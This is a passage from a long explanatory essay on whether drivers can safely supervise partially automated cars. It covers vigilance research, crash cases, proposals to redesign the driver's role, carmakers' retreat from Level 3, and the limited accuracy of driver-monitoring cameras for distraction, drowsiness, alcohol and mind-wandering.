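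Missy Cummings, who teaches engineering and computing at George Mason University, expects hands-free systems to make this worse. In an Associated Press story that WDBO carried in March 2026, she said that drivers allowed to take their hands off the wheel "will also … likely take their minds off the driving task". In The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, compares the effect of automation to a sedative. She says people will find something else to do or zone out.

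A German study published by VDA, the country's car industry association, tested the idea that drivers who take their hands off the wheel also stop paying attention. It compared hands-free systems that monitor gaze with systems that require hands on the wheel. Drivers of the hands-free systems watched the road as much or more, and they took no longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits. VDA has an obvious interest in this result, but it is plausible because the hands-free cars also had better monitors. The study only partly answers Cummings, because both groups used partial automation and it doesn't show how much attention either group lost compared with ordinary driving. Gaze is also only an indirect sign of attention.

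Google reached Cummings's conclusion by watching its own employees. In 2012 and 2013 it lent them prototype cars that drove themselves on highways, told them to pay attention, and filmed them. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters in 2017 that the recordings showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at speed. He said they had lost awareness of their surroundings and would have found it hard to take over. Google dropped the supervised product and then developed cars that need no driver.

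The volunteers' behaviour is striking because they knew about the cameras, but it is less clear what it implies about monitoring. The cameras recorded lapses for Google to review later, whereas a modern system would have sounded an alert within seconds and perhaps locked the sleeper out of the automation. Google also gave examples without reporting how often lapses occurred, and Waymo has since built its business on cars that need no human supervision. The trial shows that instructions and the knowledge of being filmed were not enough to prevent lapses, which few people who consider driver monitoring a solvable engineering problem would now dispute.

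The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is harder to blame on careless owners, because the driver was employed to supervise the car. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The NTSB concluded that the operator had failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber, which rarely reviewed its recordings of operators and had removed the second operator from its test cars.

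Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, discusses the crash alongside research showing that supervisors respond more slowly the longer a car has been driving itself. That may have played a part, but the crash fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency better than Mackworth's decrement, because the operator was looking at a phone and had stopped watching. The crash supports both sides of the debate, since the operator did not stay attentive despite being paid and formally obliged to, and Uber had no effective way of noticing in time.

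### What train drivers learned to do

Railways have tried to enforce attention for much longer than carmakers. A dead-man's pedal stops the train if the driver releases it, and a periodic vigilance device requires the driver to press a button or respond in some other small way at intervals. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, review earlier studies of these devices and report a recurring weakness: the response becomes automatic with practice, so drivers can keep giving it correctly even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation have declined.

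This is about as close as existing research comes to a long-term trial of attention alerts. Steering-wheel reminders closely resemble it, since a driver who nudges the wheel every half-minute is doing much the same thing as the train driver who presses the button. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

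A gaze camera requires a more useful response, since a driver who looks up may at least see a hazard. But glancing up is a small movement that people can also learn to make without thinking. The AAA testers deliberately held off camera alerts and learned to do so for longer with practice. It is more worrying that train drivers apparently did this without meaning to.

Bosch and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway. After a tiring, hour-long memory task, heart rate variability and breathing changed as expected, while blink duration and behaviour showed no clear pattern. These results are consistent with drivers performing normally while showing physical signs of fatigue, but the groups were tiny and brain activity showed no clear pattern either. The fatigue may also have been mild.

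Their review also bears on Norman's warning about the middle stage of automation. On trains that accelerate and brake automatically while the driver supervises, drivers reported a lower workload but more fatigue than at the next higher level of automation.

### Does the laboratory carry over to the road?

A common reply to the critics is that watching a dial has little to do with driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) examined this claim in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. From the most-cited vigilance research, they identified 18 features of the situations that produce the decrement, such as rare signals, frequent background noise and a prolonged task. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving vigilance. Tasks in which the signal and the response both belonged to normal driving had on average only 36% of the features, compared with 64%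 for artificial tasks that researchers had added to the drive.

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that driving research overlaps little with the classic vigilance decrement, but much of the low overlap reflects poor reporting. The publications left 46% of the driving tasks' features unspecified, and only about 18% were clearly contrary to the classic situation, compared with about 23% for the artificial tasks. Only a fifth of the driving tasks had a stated signal rate. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers had not yet established what vigilance means on the road than that drivers escape the decrement. Partial automation also takes away most of the steering, which is one of the main differences between a driver and Mackworth's observers.

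Even in classic vigilance research, performance on some tasks declined little or not at all over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours without much decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Traffic might keep a driver engaged in a similar way. But in another experiment, the performance of people watching three displays declined from the first signal, and nobody has fully reconciled the two results.

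Driving studies have produced some exceptions too. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study that recorded brain activity during manual and automated driving, found no overall effect of time on responses to hazards, though responses were slightly slower under automation. In the best-known field example, the MIT group's reviewers judged its Tesla drivers vigilant in every difficult situation. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (2016), Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues had people look away from the road for various lengths of time and then showed them a scene that might contain a hazard. The time spent looking away did not affect whether, or how fast, people detected an imminent hazard.

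The last result is encouraging for alert design because it suggests that drivers who look up will notice an obvious danger straight ahead without further prompting. But participants only had to press a button, and they knew that a scene was coming and that it might be hazardous. A real driver also has to judge what the car will do about the danger, and some drivers have crashed while looking straight ahead.

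Trained test drivers might also supervise well where owners do not. They can work short shifts, and their employers can brief them, review their recordings and dismiss them. This idea has some laboratory support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and the vigilance decrement then disappeared. But a task probably becomes automatic most easily when the signals always look alike, and automated cars fail in varied ways. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts become complacent also counts against relying on training alone. The Tempe crash can't settle the matter, because a single death under poor oversight is weak evidence of how often well-managed operators miss something. If test drivers do supervise well, that will be a good reason to trust road tests of driverless cars,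 but a weaker reason to sell partial automation to people who get no training and answer to no employer.

### The step to "fundamental"

Critics start from the well-established finding that people who watch for rare events get worse at it, usually within half an hour, even when they are motivated. Good evidence also shows that automation makes drivers more fatigued and less engaged, and that telling them to pay attention is not enough. The size of the decline on real roads and its cause are much less certain.

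Greenlee's group tested people without attention alerts, and Google filmed its employees for later review, so this evidence does not show that supervision fails under the best available monitor. To call the limit fundamental in the strong sense, critics still need to show that monitoring cannot make up for the loss of attention.

Under the earlier formula, in which the remaining lapses are *k*(1 − *dr*), monitored supervision matches driving by hand when *dr*, the share of lapses that the monitor detects and an alert corrects in time, equals 1 − 1/*k*. Suppose that manual drivers keep detecting signals at the starting rate and that each missed signal counts as a lapse. If partial automation lowers detection from 85% to 75%, *k* is about 1.7 and *dr* has to reach 0.4. A monitor that detects 80% of lapses would be enough if its alerts corrected half of those in time. If detection falls from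 90% to 63%, a 30% drop like the one in the 2018 simulator study, *k* is 3.7 and *dr* has to reach 0.73. If the monitor detects 90% of lapses, its alerts would then have to correct about four in five of those in time.

The first target looks achievable and the second very demanding, so the argument depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well on the road. It also depends on the kind of lapse. For a driver reading a phone, *d* could be close to 1 with a good camera. For a rested driver who faces forward but has stopped taking in the traffic, it could be close to 0 however strict the alert rule. The railway research suggests that *r* may fall as drivers get used to answering alerts. Critics would have a strong case if these forward-facing lapses made up a large share of the dangerous ones.

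*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* would put the burden of proof on the carmaker. It says that asking people to supervise highly capable automation is unreasonable "unless there is a solid basis" for ensuring that they pay attention and can react in time.

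## The case for changing the driver's role

A carmaker could also meet that burden by changing what it asks the driver to do. People who favour this accept most of what the critics say about watching, including that drivers tire of it and that reliable automation makes it harder. They argue that stricter monitoring leaves the underlying problem in place, because the car has taken away the work that used to keep the driver attentive. They think some forms of partial automation could still work, since a designer can choose which work the car takes away.

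In the formula used earlier, better sensors raise *d* and better alerts raise *r*, whereas changing the driver's task lowers *k*, the factor by which automation multiplies dangerous lapses. With the same invented values (*d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5), cutting *k* from 2 to 1.3 would reduce the remaining lapses from 1.1 times those of manual driving to about 0.7 times, even if the monitor did not improve. Redesign can therefore be combined with monitoring, and the NTSB has called for both designs that keep drivers engaged and better cameras.

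*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) sorts the proposals into six groups. A designer can drop the supervisory role, limit how long or where drivers perform it, or make drivers feel more responsible than they strictly are. The other three keep the role and support it with training and rewards, displays that help drivers understand the automation, or cues tied to the traffic around the car.

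Their review is more useful for seeing the range of recommendations than for ranking them. Three raters classified the recommendations of 34 papers on supervising automation, only two of which were about cars. All three agreed on the main category for just six papers. Fewer than about 5% of the papers recommended dropping the supervisor's role, but the search was for ways to keep attention, so it would tend to miss papers that recommended this.

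### Letting the driver steer

The mildest change is cooperative steering, which keeps the automation on while the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers gently, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation should not explain much of the result.

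The owners watched highway videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make, with the automation on. In one, nothing happened. In another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. The owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with the other owners.

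| Situation in the video | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Trailer steady on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Trailer weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The two groups' answers about hands differed only when there was something to worry about, which looks like a response to danger. The gap in steering was widest on the empty road, so it may reflect a general habit. All of these differences are relative. If half of the owners without cooperative steering would keep their hands off beside the weaving trailer, a 48% reduction lowers the share to 26%, but if only a tenth would, the share falls to about 5%.

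Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to steer when doing so switches the system off, because turning it on again is a nuisance. A Tesla driver has to reactivate Autopilot. Super Cruise can resume by itself, but only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay. Yet most owners of both kinds of system believed that theirs stayed on when they steered. If the nuisance had deterred them, more of them would probably have known that steering switched the system off. Mueller answers that the design influences drivers without their noticing. That is possible, since people often form habits without being able to state the rule behind them.

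The other explanation is that different people buy different cars. Owners chose their own brands, and the survey compared two brands with two others, so a difference in caution between Ford and Tesla buyers, for example, could look like an effect of the steering. A study could avoid this problem by lending the same drivers both kinds of system, but not by surveying more owners of the same four brands.

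The survey is also limited because it relies on stated intentions. Someone watching a short video of a swerving trailer has already noticed the trailer, so the survey measures what drivers say they would do after spotting a hazard. The case against supervision is mostly about drivers failing to spot the hazard.

Cooperative steering is also common already. Most systems in the IIHS ratings, including BlueCruise, did well on it, yet drivers were using BlueCruise in both fatal crashes that NTSB investigated. These crashes show that cooperative steering isn't enough, though two crashes can't show that it's useless.

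### Busy hands or a busy mind

Cooperative steering lets the driver steer but keeps the car in its lane if the driver does nothing. Haptic shared control requires the driver's input: the driver feels the car's suggested steering as a force on the wheel but has to supply some of the effort. Cabrall and colleagues report that in a 2012 simulator study by Mulder and colleagues, haptic shared control improved safety performance and made steering steadier. They also describe a 2016 simulator study in which Janssen used automation only as a backup to a driver who was steering. Drivers kept their lane better with this arrangement than with one in which the car handed control back and forth, and they also liked it more.

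Required steering should help with attention because nobody can steer for long without looking at the road, whereas anyone can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. But staying in a lane takes only part of a driver's attention, and people who drive entirely by hand also read phones and run into stopped cars. Required steering should therefore bring *k* closer to 1 but not below it. It also removes much of the comfort that people pay for, which is probably why carmakers have preferred optional steering.

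In 2007, Don Norman proposed that the car keep precise control but feel loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then take more care. A simulator study by Price and colleagues lends this a little support, since drivers' trust changed with how tightly the automation held the centre of the lane. The looseness is a clever display if it accurately reflects how well the automation is performing. But drivers may learn to ignore faked looseness once they find that nothing bad follows, and Cabrall and colleagues note that some would call it unethical deception.

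### Fewer roads, lower speeds, shorter spells

Restricting the automation, for example to lower speeds, does not require drivers to be more attentive. A driver who can see a stopped car 500 feet ahead reaches it in 4.9 seconds at 70 mph and 8.5 seconds at 40 mph, and the driver's car has about a third as much kinetic energy at the lower speed. Lower speeds can also help the automation. In Ford's cruise control, the limitation on braking for stationary vehicles applied only above 65 mph.

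A rule that limits partial automation to easy roads reduces the number of failures, but it may leave the driver less ready for those that remain. Carmakers usually allow partial automation on highways first, because highways have no junctions or pedestrians and the automation works well there. Those are also the roads where the driver has least to do and where, as Merat and Lee pointed out in 2012, a driver who is needed has to take back control fastest.

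Time limits address the vigilance decrement most directly, since it usually appears within the first half-hour. Cabrall and colleagues suggest adapting the rest-reminder timers already in many cars. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, operators who temporarily took back control of an automated task monitored it better afterwards. But the periods between switches can be too short. When Scallen and colleagues had people switch between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, the shorter cycles improved performance on the task but made people work harder and disrupted their other tasks.

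In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, the car returned control to the driver either at fixed intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the predictable, fixed-interval handovers. This is only one simulator study, but the result makes sense, because a driver who has been looking away isn't ready to take over. It is evidence against using a driver monitor to decide when to return control, but not against using one to sound an alert.

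A timed return to manual driving seems the most promising of these restrictions. It follows from the best-established finding in the research, and a carmaker could introduce it with software. But it would annoy owners, who might switch the automation back on as soon as the timer allowed.

### Games and conversation

Others would keep the automation as it is and give the driver something to do. One theory behind this is that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little and grows again when it demands more. If so, a moderate extra task could leave the driver with more attention for the road.

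In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a Renault converted to Level 3 automation. Forty people rode in it on a closed test track in Australia, at up to 50 km/h, with a safety driver beside them. They watched videos during about half an hour of more varied driving, then sat through seven dull three-minute laps with nothing to do. At the start of the sixth lap, a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked with 25 of them for two minutes, while the other 15 had no conversation. The assistant asked questions such as what they could see around them or whether they had noticed any wildlife.

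The participants rated their sleepiness on a scale from 1 (least sleepy) to 9 (most sleepy). The overall average rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 by the fifth lap. After the conversation, ratings fell in the group that had talked to the assistant and were significantly lower than in the group that had not (p = 0.028). Video showed the first group smiling, gesturing and looking around more. In interviews, nearly everyone said the assistant helped them wake up, including people who found it boring.

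That is decent evidence that a conversation can make people feel more alert for a moment. The last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The participants weren't very sleepy to begin with, as their average rating never reached the middle of the scale. They knew an assistant might speak to them and may have guessed its purpose. Cockram and colleagues did not report eye-tracking data or how well people handled the takeover that followed, so the results don't show whether anyone would have noticed a hazard sooner. Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring systems, co-funded the work and employed two of the authors.

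An earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues came closer to measuring readiness. Drivers who heard a voice speak to them every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive reported less sleepiness and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up, drivers with the voice were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. But the voice gave hazard alerts as well as making general conversation, so the conversation may not explain all of the improvement.

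The content of the task probably matters more than how lively it is. A quiz about football could keep drivers awake but with their minds on football. A question about the traffic at least requires them to look outside, although one of Cockram's participants worried that drivers would watch the scenery instead of the road ahead. Drivers who had not become sleepy were also more likely to call the assistant a distraction. These concerns matter more at Level 2, where the conversation competes with the driver's job of watching the road, than in the Level 3 car, where drivers did not have that job.

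A better approach may be to give the driver part of the driving. Lütteken and colleagues simulated a highway car that steered and controlled its speed but left lane changes to the driver, with points for considerate choices. Drivers became more cooperative in traffic. BMW sells a similar system without the points. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Turkish report on the company's plans, BMW's Motorway Assistant can change lanes once the driver approves by looking in the correct direction. This makes a useful glance part of the decision to change lanes. But on an empty road, where boredom is worst, a driver may have no lane change to approve for half an hour.

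Giving drivers more work could also make their supervision worse. In the simulator experiment with vehicles at foggy intersections, drivers who had more to inspect detected fewer hazards. If supervision fails because it exhausts people, extra tasks will make it fail sooner.

### Handing the watching to the car

The most radical proposal is to stop asking drivers to supervise the automation. Banks and colleagues (2018) filmed people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on real roads and saw signs of complacency and overtrust. They argued that a person should either drive, with the car helping with steering or speed but not both, or not drive at all. By their reasoning, carmakers should go straight to Level 4, because a Level 3 car still relies on the person as a fallback.

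Level 3 removes the hardest part of the job, noticing trouble after hours of uneventful driving. The takeover request also makes clear that the driver must act, which an attention alert does not. But the driver depends on the car to issue that request early enough, and a driver who may have been reading then has to work out what the traffic is doing. If the car fails to detect a hazard, nobody else is watching for it. A Level 3 car still needs a driver monitor to check that the driver hasn't fallen asleep. The problem therefore becomes whether the driver can take over in time, which researchers study in separate experiments.

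Speed makes that problem harder. A car that gives ten seconds' notice has to keep driving safely for another 167 metres at 60 km/h, or 361 metres at 130 km/h. This helps explain why the first Level 3 systems worked only in slow traffic, where drivers benefit least from them.

The driver must also resume supervising whenever the car leaves its permitted conditions. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' New Self-Driving Tech*, written in 2023 before the American launch of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, explains that the car dropped back to Level 2 when conditions did not suit Level 3, and that people might struggle to tell which functions belonged to which level. An owner could be allowed to read at 35 mph but have to watch the road at 50 mph. The difference matters because Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes its car caused at Level 3, while the driver remained liable at Level 2.

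### Carmakers go back to supervision

Level 3 has so far failed commercially in Europe and the United States. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the more limited American version worked at up to 40 mph, in clear daylight, on certain highways in California and Nevada, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in 2026, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs.

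BMW has made the same choice for the updated 7 Series. Its Level 3 option cost 6,000 euros and worked at up to 60 km/h. DonanımHaber expected the replacement, a hands-free Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h, to cost about 1,450 euros. BMW also blamed the cost of development and of meeting regulations, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. Padeanu reported in November 2026 that the company was continuing development despite weak demand (*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis declared its own Level 3 system ready in February 2025 but shelved it before any customer could buy it, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

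Mercedes's plans are less settled than some headlines imply. Perez writes in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company intends to skip Level 3 and pursue Level 4, which its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. But according to Auto.cz, Mercedes has also said it is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, without giving a date. Most likely, Level 3 has become a lower priority.

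This means that the most complete escape from supervision is years away for most car buyers, though not that Level 3 is unsafe or that drivers would refuse a version that worked at normal highway speeds. Carmakers are meanwhile extending supervision to more kinds of driving. Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot is a Level 2 system that works on highways and also handles junctions, turns and traffic lights in cities. German customers should be able to order it in the first half of 2027. In December 2025, a Bloomberg reporter tried the simpler version already on sale in San Francisco, and braked and steered around a double-parked truck because the car was reacting too slowly. The reporter's article in The Business Times, *What I learned ‘driving’ a Mercedes with next-level AI*, says it would be easy to become "too disconnected from the act of driving".

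## What a driver monitor can and cannot detect

Carmakers that return to supervised driving still need a way to detect when supervision has failed. How well a monitor does this depends heavily on the kind of failure. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the floor, but a driver who daydreams with eyes on the road looks much like an attentive one. Researchers check the software against the *ground truth*, an independent record of the driver's real state, so a poor record produces a poor estimate of accuracy.

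### Eyes off the road

Ground truth is easiest to establish for off-road glances, because a tester can look at a chosen spot for a known time. But independent accuracy figures for production cars are scarce. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* and found no published accuracy results from a standard test for any system on the market. AAA and IIHS measured how soon alerts came, but not what share of off-road glances a car detects or how often it alerts a driver who is watching the road.

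Most known causes of failure are practical. Deans and colleagues list glasses, facial hair, skin colour, narrow eye openings and unusual posture. The specification of one retrofit device excludes people with only one eye, white eyebrows, or scars or deep wrinkles around the eyebrows. Suppliers and fleet operators told the reviewers that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, though suppliers have an interest in saying so.

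Failing to see the driver's face is less dangerous than misreading it, because software can usually detect when it cannot find the eyes. Mercedes's Level 3 system would not switch on if the camera could not find them. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes an on-road evaluation and accessories that obscure the driver's face, so it should expose some failures that IIHS's daylight tests without sunglasses would miss.

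### Phones

A monitor can infer phone use from where the driver looks, or it can recognise the phone itself in the image. The European distraction rule takes the first approach, measuring how long the driver looks down at the area in front of them, whatever they are looking at. Some systems also look for a run of short glances away from the road, which is typical of someone reading and typing while driving. Neither gaze pattern is a reliable sign of phone use if the driver holds the phone in the line of sight. Recognising the phone would help in that case, but it would not show that a driver is absorbed in a hands-free call.

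A person can again establish the ground truth fairly easily by checking the video. But Deans and colleagues compared five add-on products, three of which are said to detect phone use, and found no independent data on how well any of the three does it. Seeing Machines claims that its fleet system cut distracted driving by 68%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

Eye and head movements alone seem to be a mediocre guide to what a driver is doing. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) describes a simulator study by Braunagel and colleagues with 73 participants. The software classified each person as reading, writing an email, watching a film or attending to the driving, and the better version was right 77% of the time. That study is old, and current cameras should do better, especially if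 the phone is also in view, but there is no good public figure for phone detection in ordinary cars.

### Sleepiness

Reported accuracy is highest for sleepiness, but the figures are often misleading. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for classifying eyes as open or closed, which does not establish sleepiness because alert people also close their eyes when they blink. The same study found that setting eyelid and mouth thresholds for each driver improved detection by 2 to 3%, because a system with a fixed threshold can mistake naturally narrow eyes for drooping ones.

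*Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025) claims 99.6% accuracy on NTHU-DDD, a widely used collection of driver videos. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* applied a stricter test to 65,929 images of four drivers from the same collection, training the software on three drivers, testing it on the fourth, and repeating this for each driver. Accuracy was modest and varied between drivers, and the researchers warned against treating the result as ready for use in cars. They also noted that many evaluations may include the same people in training and testing, which lets software learn individual faces instead of sleepiness. The two studies used different software, so such overlap may not explain the whole gap, but carmakers need the stricter test because their software must work on drivers who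 were not in the training data.

A review cited by Deans and colleagues found accuracies from 72% to 99.6% for camera systems, mostly in laboratories and often with people who were pretending to yawn. Performance can drop by more than 40% when light is poor or something covers the face, according to *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a 2026 review. Infrared lamps should help in poor light but not when the face is covered.

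A deeper difficulty is establishing how drowsy drivers really are, so that a monitor can be tested against it. Researchers commonly use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A separate European rule on drowsiness requires the car to give a warning by level 8, when a driver is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. But sleepy people are poor judges of their own state. *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds*, a Virginia Tech study, compared drivers' self-ratings with several other measures and found that the self-ratings identified 64% to 74% of drowsy periods and gave false alarms in 22% to 32% of alert ones. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of people with and without sleep apnoea, found that accidents were associated with eye closure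 but not with how sleepy people said they felt.

Asking drivers to rate their sleepiness may briefly make them more alert. The Swedish traffic safety centre SAFER describes a project to test this. If asking has this effect, the ratings understate how sleepy the drivers were when the camera recorded them a moment earlier.

*Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) combined four datasets that identified drowsy or fatigued people in three ways. Two used self-ratings by people in Level 3 cars, and one used ratings by observers who watched the faces of drivers supervising Level 2 automation. The fourth labelled people as fatigued because they had just exercised. A detector could therefore do well on one dataset and badly on another without any fault in the camera. Observers' ratings also favour cameras, because both rely on the face.

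Carmakers run their own validation tests for the European rule, with at least ten participants, on the road or in a simulator. If ten participants each had one drowsy episode and the system caught all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such episodes in the wider population, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The most encouraging evidence from real cars concerns severe sleepiness. Bosch and colleagues cite an on-road study of badly sleep-deprived drivers in which blink measurements reliably detected impairment, including drivers leaving their lane or having to end the drive early. But blinks did not clearly reveal the mental fatigue of their own train drivers, so a camera is likely to be much better at spotting a driver close to sleep than one whose alertness has begun to fade. (Closed eyes are easy to see, though some drivers still fall asleep with partial automation on.)

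### Alcohol

Alcohol has the best ground truth after gaze, because a blood or breath test measures it directly. It also has some of the best evidence from a real car. In *Moving Beyond the Simulator* (Deuber, Langer and colleagues, 2025), 54 people drove on a test track, 31 of them in the group that drank alcohol. The car had an industry-standard monitoring camera, and the researchers tested the software only on drivers who were not in its training data.

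They scored the software by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen impaired driver a higher score than a randomly chosen sober one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the camera alone, the AUROC was 0.79 for detecting any alcohol and 0.75 for detecting a blood alcohol level above 0.05 g/dL, the limit that the World Health Organization recommends. An earlier simulator study had reached 0.88 and 0.79 with camera data, so detection was somewhat less accurate in a real car.

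Adding data on steering, pedals and the car's motion raised the track results to 0.84 and 0.80. But partial automation does most of the steering and pedal work, so the camera-only figures are closer to what a monitor in a Level 2 car could achieve. Even the camera-only figures come from people driving by hand, and drunk people supervising automation may use their eyes differently.

The system's error rates are far too high for it to act alone. Even with the extra data, the version meant to detect drivers above the limit missed 36% of cases and wrongly flagged 16% of sober ones. At one decision a minute, the average sober driver would get nearly ten false alarms an hour. Deuber and colleagues accept that stopping the car would require fewer false positives.

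In *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared a camera with police officers who watched videos of 36 people in a simulator. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 for alcohol levels of at least 0.05. For levels of at least 0.08, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64, probably because this threshold separated drunk drivers from slightly less drunk ones. The researchers concluded that neither was accurate enough without further confirmation. But the camera's measurements explained 36% of the variation in how steadily people kept their lane, against 22% for the officers' ratings. Eye movements may therefore reveal impairment, which is what matters for safety, better than they reveal the amount of alcohol.

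Companies are announcing products before better results are available. In 2025 Smart Eye, a Swedish supplier, said its product for commercial vehicles could detect intoxication in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Not so fast driver monitoring systems put on biometric brakes*. Independent checks will be slow because testing such systems with people who have been drinking raises serious safety and ethical problems, as *Development and Verification of a Testing Methodology for Driver Alcohol Intoxication Detection* notes. One alternative is to test drivers before they set off. In *Beyond Breathalyzers*, Stent, Gideon and colleagues (2025) tried eye-movement tests that a car's camera could run, but only in a laboratory with 51 people, 20 of whom had been drinking.

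### Mind-wandering, and why gaze is not attention

A driver who has noticed brake lights ahead and one who is thinking about something else can produce the same gaze record. A driver who looks away from the forward road to check a mirror may also be supervising well. Earlier research reviewed by Deuber and colleagues found that drunk drivers look more at the road area than sober drivers do, so a simple gaze timer could rate them as more attentive.

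Researchers have no external record of when a person's mind wanders. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* calls mind-wandering "looking without seeing" and says researchers can establish it only by asking people at intervals or having them report it when they notice it. Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, used the first method. For five days, participants drove a dull motorway for 20 minutes, did a mentally tiring task and drove the route back, while occasional tones prompted them to say whether their minds had wandered. They often said yes, and did so no less often by the end of the five days. But each answer describes only the moment before the tone, and the question brings the driver's mind back to the present.

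Researchers can get a firmer ground truth by giving drivers a distracting task at known times. In the simulator study *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), people did mental arithmetic in varying levels of traffic and could use adaptive cruise control when they liked. But deliberate arithmetic differs from mind-wandering, so software that detects one may miss the other.

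Several eye signals change when the mind wanders. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, reports fewer and longer fixations, more blinks and more widely scattered gaze when people view scenes. *Oculometric variations during mind wandering* also found more blinks and more scattered gaze, though in only two people. *Mind Wandering in a Multimodal Reading Setting* cites a meditation experiment in which the pupils became smaller. Most of this evidence comes from people sitting in front of screens. In a car, bridges and tunnels change the light and therefore pupil size, and traffic changes where a driver needs to look.

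These signals are also not specific to mind-wandering. Alcohol lengthens fixations and blinks, and tired people also blink differently. A monitor might therefore detect unusual eye behavior without identifying the cause, even though daydreaming and drunkenness require very different responses.

Physiological sensors have a similar weakness. Heart rate and breathing were the most promising signs of fatigue in the train drivers, but they reflect how aroused the body is. A calm, attentive driver may therefore produce much the same readings as a calm, absent-minded one. Bosch and colleagues learned little from skin conductance, and vibration and connection faults disrupted their recordings on the real railway. Brain recordings come closer to measuring attention, but their markers depend heavily on the task and can become much less valid outside the laboratory.

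Detection also takes time, because a detector must record many blinks and fixations before it can identify a change in their pattern. Deuber and colleagues used 60 seconds of data for each decision, and accuracy fell with shorter periods. That delay is acceptable for alcohol, which affects a whole trip, but a daydream may begin and end within 60 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels more than a mile.

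The most promising way to narrow the gap is to compare the driver's gaze with what is happening on the road. *EyeCue* (2026) combines eye tracking with video from the driver's viewpoint because gaze data alone lack this context. If a lorry is merging and the driver hasn't looked at it, an alert is useful whatever the reason. The paper reports that suitable data are scarce. The method also cannot show that a driver who looked at the lorry took it in. The European distraction rule doesn't require cars to detect this kind of distraction, on the grounds that the technology is too immature.

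### Why a 90% detector can be wrong half the time

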